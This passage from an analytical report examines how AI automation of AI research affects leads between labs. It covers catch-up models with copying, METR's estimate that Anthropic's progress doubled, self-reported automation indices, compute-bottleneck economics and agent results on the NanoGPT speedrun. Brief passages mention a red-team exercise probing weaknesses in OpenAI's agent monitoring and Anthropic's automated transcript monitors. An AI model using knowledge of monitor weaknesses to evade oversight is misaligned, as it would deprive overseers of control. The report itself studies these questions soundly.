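By contrast, a follower that copies nothing and has the same compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even though it starts six months behind, because compute has grown since the leader was at the same stage. Gan also calculates that the follower needs 7.6 months if copying supplies 41% of its initial progress, and 9.1 months if copying supplies 61%.

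A leader can make up for a short lead by having much more compute. Suppose it wants about seven months before a follower that copies nothing could catch up. According to Gan, it needs a lead of 11.6 months over a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months over one with half its compute, and 4.9 months over one with a quarter.

### What copying does to a leader that keeps going

If a follower copies a fixed share of the gap each month, its lag in months has a limit. Suppose that Alder automates its research and goes from five points a month to 20, while Birch's own research still gives it one. Birch copies more as the gap widens, and the gap stops growing when Birch also gains 20 points a month, 19 of them from copying. That happens at a gap of 19 / 0.133, or about 143 points. Alder's lead in points has grown almost fivefold, but at 20 points a month it is only about seven months of progress,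 up from six before. However fast Alder goes, the lag can't settle above 1 / 0.133 = 7.5 months. With Gan's figure of 10.6% a month, the limit is 9.4 months.

This conclusion depends on the follower being able to copy twice as much when the gap is twice as large. Suppose instead that Birch has too few people and chips to absorb more than four points a month, however much there is to learn. It then gains five points a month in total, against Alder's 20. After a year the gap has grown from 30 points to 210 and the lag from six months to ten and a half, and both are still growing. People who expect automation to make a lead permanent are in effect assuming that copying has a limit of this kind, or that the leader can reduce the share that leaks.

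Gan also finds that a slower leader keeps its place if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. In the calibration, the leader stays ahead of this weak follower if it keeps about 0.86% of its compute on capability research. If it uses only 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. Against a follower with equal compute, the leader could not cut its research this far and stay ahead.

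A given gap also takes less time to close the longer the leader waits. If two countries both pause for two years, the gap between them doesn't change, but their compute keeps growing. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but 8.6 months if it secretly restarts after one year and 5.7 months if it does so after two. Two labs that paused would face the same problem.

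The leader can lengthen its lead by slowing the follower's research or by leaking less. Halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. None of these changes would make a six-month lead permanent.

All of Gan's inputs are illustrative. The lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The 81% is calculated from those two figures, not measured from how much any country copies. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speeds and the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that 94% of the follower's progress came from copying, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

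Nobody has fitted the equation to companies. Two American frontier labs probably differ less in compute than Gan's two countries do, so the 4.4-month case is the better guide to how quickly one lab could catch up with another that stopped.

### Several labs at once

With more than two labs, followers can learn from one another as well as from the leader. Burtsev describes this with a grid of numbers called the reproduction matrix, in which each row stands for the lab that receives an improvement and each column for the lab that made it. Each number measures how much of an improvement reappears at the receiving lab in the next generation of models, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. The numbers on the diagonal measure what each lab gets from its own improvements.

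In an invented example with three labs, an improvement in one lab produces further improvements in the next generation, 0.7 times as large in the same lab and 0.2 times as large in each of the other two. A lab on its own is below the threshold of one, and after ten generations only 3% of an improvement is left. But if all three labs improve by one unit, each has 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 units in the next generation and 2.6 after ten. The growth factor that repeated rounds settle into, here 1.1, is called the spectral radius of the matrix of these rates. Burtsev proves that the group amplifies its own progress when this factor is above one, even if no member would do so alone.

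The group can speed up while the leader's advantage disappears. Suppose that only Alder improves, by one unit. A generation later, Alder has 0.7 units and the others have 0.2 each, so its advantage has halved to 0.5. After another generation, Alder has 0.57 and the others have 0.32 each, so its advantage has halved again to 0.25.

Alder might therefore keep its discoveries to itself while still learning from the others. In this example, the factor for the whole group then drops from 1.1 to 0.9. Alder gains twice as much as each rival, but progress is slower, and neither the group nor Alder is above the threshold any longer. Alder would have to raise its own factor above one before it could do without the others.

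Burtsev simulates three cases, each with several competitors. Two are the closed labs and the open group mentioned earlier. The closed labs gradually drift apart because the strongest keeps the full benefit of each improvement while the others lose part of theirs. In the third, rival blocs of countries put more effort into research than the open group does, but they share less and do so unevenly. The crossing times below are when the first competitor reaches human-level AI and then AI that is far better than human.

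| Case | Research effort | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Years to human-level AI | Years to far superhuman AI | Years between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | 1.0 | 3.6 months | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open group | 0.8 | 6 months | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs | 1.2 | 12 months | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

The open group reaches far superhuman AI sooner than the closed labs even though it puts in 20% less effort and waits longer for each improvement to feed back, so strong sharing more than makes up for both disadvantages. The rival blocs' extra effort helps them reach human-level AI first, but the open group overtakes them on the way to far superhuman AI.

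The table is useful only for comparing the cases. Its years are not forecasts, because the inputs are illustrative and Burtsev calibrated the timeline to expert surveys in which human-level AI arrives around 2050. The table also doesn't show how far behind the second competitor is.

Forethought argues that if growth speeds up with size, a country with 25% of the world's output can't outgrow the rest without trading, because the other 75% can trade with one another and grow faster. Similarly, a leading lab that shuts itself off could fall behind a group of followers that share with one another.

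Burtsev's model suggests another kind of lasting advantage, which is a shorter cycle for building and testing new models. More researchers and chips speed up a lab's progress, but in the basic model they don't change whether the lab is above the threshold. Once a lab has plenty of both, its speed depends on how long an improvement takes to feed back into the next model. If each generation multiplies an improvement by 1.5 and takes six months, the improvement can grow at most 1.5² = 2.25-fold in a year. With a three-month cycle, it can grow at most 1.5⁴, or about fivefold. A lab with a shorter cycle could therefore pull ahead of a richer one.

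A lab that has just crossed the threshold would have trouble noticing, because the extra growth starts from zero and looks like ordinary progress at first. Its rivals would have even less evidence of the change.

### Which assumption does what

The models are more consistent than they seem, because each changes a different assumption. The strength of the feedback loop mainly determines how large a capability gap a one-month lead produces, while the number of months between the labs depends on whether they have the same resources and how much knowledge passes between them.

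| Assumption | Lag in time | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same loop and same resources at each stage, no copying | Holds | Shrinks if E is below 1, holds at 1, grows above 1 |
| The leader always has more resources, a stronger loop or a shorter cycle | Grows | Usually grows |
| Equal and growing compute on every date, no copying | Shrinks | Can still grow if AI speeds up research enough |
| Most progress comes from public research | Shrinks | Grows slightly |
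| The follower copies a fixed share of the gap each month | Settles below a limit | Widens if the leader speeds up, then levels off at the leader's new speed |
| The follower can copy only a fixed amount each month, and the leader speeds up | Grows | Grows |
| Several labs of similar strength share most of what they learn | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| The leader stops or reaches a limit on further progress | Ends when the follower arrives | Shrinks to nothing |

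## How much AI is speeding up AI research, and at which labs

Each month of lead produces a larger capability gap when the feedback loop runs faster, so it matters how fast the loop runs today and whether it runs faster at one lab than at the others. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the most important part is METR's November 2026 assessment.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

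From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working on Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the data covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

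METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if there is a clear way to check the answer, such as a test that a bug fix has to pass. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most METR staff on the project held this view, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

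The published part of the estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Both indexes use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so a point on one index may not equal a point on the other.

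METR estimated the speed-up by comparing the slope of the scores before October 2025 with the slope since, which was 1.9 times as steep. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, gives the newer slope as 29 points a year, so the older one must have been about 15. At the newer rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within METR's chosen method. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1, almost no speed-up, to 2.9. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum, which can hide further progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the estimate could be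 too high because Anthropic may have fitted its models too closely to the benchmarks, or because its earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the 1.9 figure is right, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but they had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. They also thought that other factors had helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

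Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from labs, though it does accept free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. It also said that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. These are reasons for some caution, but an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably not have published such wide ranges.

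### Anthropic's speed-up or everyone's

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations, which have different implications for the race between labs.

Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated how fast it was improving. If so, its true speed-up is smaller than 1.9, and the 1.4 may be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Their scores would then exaggerate how fast they had been improving, and the 1.4 would be too low. In that case Anthropic has sped up a great deal, and its rivals' true pace is hard to judge.

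The 1.4 combines Anthropic's models with those of other labs, so it doesn't estimate how much the other labs alone have sped up. Suppose the whole field went from 20 points a year to 28, a ratio of 1.4, while Anthropic went from 15 to 29. Anthropic's pace would have nearly doubled, but because it started slower, it would now be only slightly faster than the field as a whole.

In a comment on METR's findings in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the frontier on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace in 2024. That speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's, and it came with reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's pace did not double until late 2025. Each lab sped up once, at a different time, so the two doublings don't add up to a fourfold speed-up of the frontier. Anthropic's doubling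 could be a delayed gain from reasoning training.

Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Epoch AI's findings support the other explanation, reasoning training. Epoch compared trends on four measures of capability across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration on three, apparently driven by reasoning models. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is also compatible with this explanation. But nostalgebraist could see only public data, while METR had evidence about how Anthropic's research works that it could not publish. If reasoning training is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should settle, because a lab can adopt a new method only once. The pace should instead keep rising as the models improve if the main cause is AI's contribution to research.

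A third possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump. Mythos, its largest family of models, was in use inside the company by March 2026, and a much larger model could raise the scores without any change in the pace of research. METR's analysis rules out a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that people who look only at public models can still argue that there was a jump with no change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This surprised informed outsiders such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

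The rankings give a rough check. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google traded first place during 2026. If Anthropic had been level with the other two in October 2025 and only it had doubled its pace, a year later it would have led by a full year of progress at the old rate. This must mean that either the others also sped up, Anthropic started behind, or its lead is in unreleased models.

### Anthropic's own measures

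In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline figure of 26 percent, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the results on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction, and a person only supervises.

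In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated with people on over 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

The 26% of tasks that Claude leads could not alone double the speed of the work. If every task originally took the same time and those tasks now took none, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the work would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Most of any doubling would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together. An obvious weakness of the index is that Claude grades itself. Counting tasks also gives the choice of what to train next the same weight as any other task, even though a few such choices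 may determine how good the next model is.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

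Anthropic has one measure that does not depend on opinion. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a real training run is unlikely to speed up by nearly as much. The test shows how quickly models have improved at a kind of work that people specify in advance.

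METR researcher Kwa (2026) examined what eight times as much code means for research. If a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed amounts, then eliminating coding time would only double the number of projects finished and the amount of code written. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work has also sped up, or that extra code can replace some of it. Kwa concludes that, under any standard economic model, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers.

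That conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Kwa says others at METR disagree with it. One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but good ones turn up about as often as before. If AI research works the same way, a lab could write eight times as much code and make discoveries only a little faster.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, carried very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, but mainly because of other evidence. By October, some of Anthropic's staff were claiming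 a twelvefold speed-up in informal polls on Slack. METR gave these polls little weight as well, since people had not thought much about their answers.

### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

In August, Anthropic published another risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR saw, was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

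The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy requires that Anthropic observe or expect its capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

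Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Four days after her article, Anthropic told investors that it had. The words "or expect" in the policy let Anthropic rely on forecasts for future models, and it said that its observations of current models were not the reason for its conclusion. Its statement is therefore partly a forecast, and is weaker evidence of a present doubling than METR's measurement. The statement also compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it does not show that the company is pulling ahead of other labs.

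### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Doubling the pace of progress does not necessarily start a self-sustaining acceleration, which requires research productivity to rise by 15% per point on Epoch AI's index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a gain of about 9%, but they wrote before METR's assessment, and their estimate rests on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

Cotra's calculation suggests that the fourfold figure might be too low. If better algorithms and more training compute each account for half of normal progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to triple for overall progress to double, because half of three plus the unchanged half is two. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.

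Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output rises as the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in output needs four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more each month just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current gain in effective labour at perhaps tenfold, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each calendar day. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that some staff report.

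By this estimate, Anthropic is ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, where the leading lab's algorithmic progress reaches three times its normal speed in January 2027.

Replacing the fourfold gain with a tenfold one, over the same 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, gives about 15% per point, the level Cunningham and colleagues say is needed. There are two reasons to think the true figure is lower. First, Anthropic had better models than Opus 4.8 by October, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points. Second, Cotra's tenfold gain is in labour alone. She assumes that chips matter as much as people, so research as a whole becomes only √10, or about 3.2, times as productive. That is about 7.5% per point, a little below the original estimate.

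METR's findings make a large speed-up from AI more credible, but they don't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. METR's method would have trouble showing this because it fits one straight line to all the scores since October 2025, which describes a faster but steady pace. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the scores curve upwards, and a year of noisy data is probably too short to distinguish a gentle curve from a line.

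The loop may still get stronger, since METR, by Lorica's account, found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But in November, METR's review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR had already said that Mythos Preview, which could work on a task for at least 16 hours, was near the limit of what its tests could measure.

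### What is known about other labs

The figures for other labs mostly describe how much they use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. One example is the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding agents. METR has also worked inside OpenAI, in a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Bot Mutiny, they were looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, so the exercise gives no estimate of research speedup to compare with Anthropic's.

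*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Anthropic's share was over 80% in May, but the two numbers are not a fair comparison because Google is a much larger company that also writes code for search, email and phones, and its figure does not separate out the people who build its AI models. Neither share measures how much of the code was needed.

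For Chinese labs, the useful evidence is how their models perform. If those models stay about seven months behind American ones on Epoch AI's index while the American labs speed up, the Chinese labs must be speeding up too, because they are making the same gains at the same pace seven months later. The index cannot show whether they do this by automating their own research or by copying.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would make labs easier to compare, but warn that none is reliable alone. Some test what AI could do, such as controlled trials that compare researchers working with and without it. Others track what labs do, including how researchers spend their time, how labs divide their compute, and how much of their research budget goes to capital such as chips instead of salaries. If a lab is replacing researchers with AI, its capital share should rise, and an accountant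 can check that share without relying on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and the split of research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. The growth rate would be the most useful for judging a lead because it directly measures the speed of discovery, but it is probably also the figure labs would least like rivals to see.

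Anthropic already publishes a little of this. Besides the 26%, its September release covered how the company supervises its agents and how it divides compute between AI development and safety. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. This part of supervision takes little staff time, so it is unlikely to slow Anthropic against a less careful rival. METR had planned to check the compute split, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

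Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Labs would then be more willing to report. But an industry total could show only that research was speeding up somewhere. To find out whether one lab was pulling ahead, a government would have to compare figures from each lab, all measured the same way.

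## How far automated researchers are held back by compute

AI research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips, so a shortage of chips can hold a lab back even as its models improve. Suppose a lab's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week, and its human researchers already think of 1,000 worth running. If the lab adds a million automated researchers, they will fill the queue almost at once, and most will have to wait. They help only if they choose better experiments, make each one use less compute, or learn something without running one.

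Cunningham and colleagues list a queue for chips to run experiments among the shortages that could push a feedback loop back below the threshold. Economists have not settled how likely this is, and some of the newest theory leaves the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers themselves. Its author notes that the model therefore can't show when a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion.

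### How easily thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution between "thinking", meaning the work of human and automated researchers, and experiment compute. The elasticity is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of thinking to experiment compute when thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to that compute. If it is above one, the two are substitutes and cheaper thinking takes a larger share of the lab's budget, while if it is below one, they are complements and experiments take a larger share.

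The usual formula, with both inputs starting at 1 and mattering equally, is

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

If the elasticity is exactly one, this becomes the square root of compute times thinking.

Suppose the price of thinking falls so that Alder gets ten times as much for the same money, while its chips for experiments stay the same. With strong substitution, an elasticity of 2.58, research goes 4.6 times as fast. With an elasticity of one, it goes √10, or 3.2, times as fast. With weak substitution, an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and research goes 2 / (1 + 1/10), or 1.8, times as fast. With an elasticity of zero, research does not speed up.

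These results are fairly close together, but they spread out as the amount of thinking increases further. With a thousand times as much thinking, research goes 330 times as fast in the strong case, 32 times as fast in the middle case and 2.0 times as fast in the weak case. Research speed has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below one, and at an elasticity of 0.5 that ceiling is twice the starting speed.

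In the race between labs, suppose Birch has three times as many chips for experiments as Alder, but Alder's better models always give it ten times as much thinking as Birch. Early on, Alder has 10 units of thinking and Birch has 1. Later, after both have automated much more of their research, Alder has 1,000 and Birch has 100. The table shows their research speeds relative to a lab with one unit of each input.

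| Elasticity of substitution | Alder, early | Birch, early | Alder, later | Birch, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 330 | 39 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 32 | 17 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

If the elasticity is one or more, Alder stays faster. At 0.83, Alder is faster at first but Birch later overtakes it, even though Alder still has ten times as much thinking. At 0.5, Birch ends up almost three times as fast as Alder. A hard limit on compute therefore favours the lab with more chips, and a better model becomes less valuable as both labs automate.

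### What the labs' budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one lab in one year, with estimates of average pay, chip rental prices, staff numbers and research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, so they could look at how far the labs shifted towards it.

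Using raw compute gives an estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor of 2.58. But testing an idea meant for a large model may take a large experiment, and using the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run instead gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

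The same research budgets can suggest that researchers can or can't replace compute, depending on how compute is measured. In a hypothetical example, researchers' pay doubles over some years, the price of a calculation halves, and a frontier model comes to need 100 times as many calculations. Relative to a researcher, a calculation then costs a quarter as much, but a frontier-sized experiment costs 25 times as much. Meanwhile, the labs spend a growing share of their research money on compute. This suggests that researchers and compute can replace each other if calculations are what matters, because the labs shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper. If frontier-sized experiments are what matters, the labs spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

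So the estimate depends on whether researchers can learn from a small experiment what would happen in a large one, and that can't be learned from budgets. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. (The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments that year implies nine times as much.) An error in this ratio would not affect the results if it stayed the same every year. But if the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong, and the one for frontier-sized experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

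Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give the same picture, and for frontier-sized experiments they do. Their raw-compute estimate of the elasticity varies more, falling to about 1.5 when they use only the years from 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 makes thinking and compute weak complements, but with equal weights the ceiling on research speed would be more than 300 times the starting speed, too high to matter soon.

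If the elasticity is below one, extra thinking eventually adds almost nothing. Acceleration could then sustain itself only if past discoveries made later ones so much easier that human researchers alone could set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Anthropic's recent speed-up is some evidence against the lowest values for the elasticity. Ajeya Cotra's calculation assumed that algorithmic progress at Anthropic had become two to three times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra thinking could at most double the pace, however many agents Anthropic ran. But the company's supply of chips was growing too, so some of the gain may have come from running more experiments.

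### Gains that appear only at scale

If the best ideas help only in large models, small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past progress came from such ideas. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they replaced the modern features of a small Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

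Together, the improvements the team tested, including the Transformer design, reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and two other changes the team could not test raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

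Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains when they trained models of different sizes. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the kind of neural network that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated a gain of 352 times from the switch to early Transformers. A better rule for dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain the researchers could account for, which was a factor of about 3,360.

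The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest models tested had about 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. If it is roughly right, a lab with little compute has gained far less from the same published ideas than a lab with a lot. The smaller lab may also fail to find the next idea, because a change that improves only large models can look worthless in a small test. This helps frontier labs keep newcomers out, but it gives a frontier lab much less advantage over another with a similar number of chips.

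*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a more hopeful picture for small labs. It estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have produced half of them. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubles every year, and the count treats all 36 as equally important. If one or two account for most of the progress, it matters a great deal whether a small lab could have produced those.

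### What agents find when experiments are cheap

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records people set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. One record introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training that developers later used to train far larger models such as Kimi K2, so ideas from small experiments sometimes carry over to larger ones. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in depth. It added that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same.

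In July 2026, METR (2026) ran agents on the contest itself to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress. Agents tend to make more progress than people on small budgets and less on large ones. Interviews with two of the most successful contestants suggested that people need about 16 hours for each 1% cut in training time, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

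METR gave agents built on six different models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and access to 32 GPUs. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy a cut of about 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a cut of about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. The horizons depend heavily on the guess about human effort. If a person would have to spend $1,000 to achieve a 1% cut, Opus 4.8's horizon is only $120. If the same cut would cost a person $10,000, the horizon is $14,400.

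The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The agents also spent 70–90% of their money on experiments, partly because METR's setup gave them constant access to chips, which they probably used wastefully. One of the two contestants told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips over all their records.

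That remark is weaker evidence about frontier labs than it seems. A full run in the contest takes less than two minutes, so results come quickly. METR notes that researchers may need millions of dollars of compute to see how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model. The contest is better evidence of what holds agents back when experiments need little compute, which in mid-2026 was a shortage of deep ideas.

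Newer models do better. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 unsupervised runs by 18 models on a version of the contest in which only the training method may change. By the company's measure of how much of a gap each model closed, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39%, Opus 5 54% and Fable 5 82%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 52%, so this skill isn't confined to American labs. Prime Intellect also found that agents are very good at trying out settings and combining known methods, but have trouble coming up with new ideas and need human records to keep improving.

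### Picking the low apples

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation for why agents start fast and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all.

In a hypothetical example, 100 improvements remain. Agents can find only 30 of them, but a dollar spent on agents finds those 30 ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. The lab should start with agents. Once they have found 22, they can find only eight of the 78 that remain, while people can find any of them. A dollar spent on people then buys about as much progress as a dollar spent on agents, so the lab should go back to people. A second copy of the agent would not have doubled the gain, because it would have looked for the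 same 30 improvements.

In this model, each new generation of AI brings a one-off jump, after which progress returns to the human pace. Progress sustains itself only if each generation can make enough new improvements to give the next a bigger boost than it received. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has few, because testing a change there is slow and expensive. They expect more in areas such as prompting, where agents can test ideas cheaply.

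One-off jumps would not let a lead compound, because Birch gets the same jump once it has an equally good model. Alder extends its lead only if, by then, it has used its gains to build something more capable.

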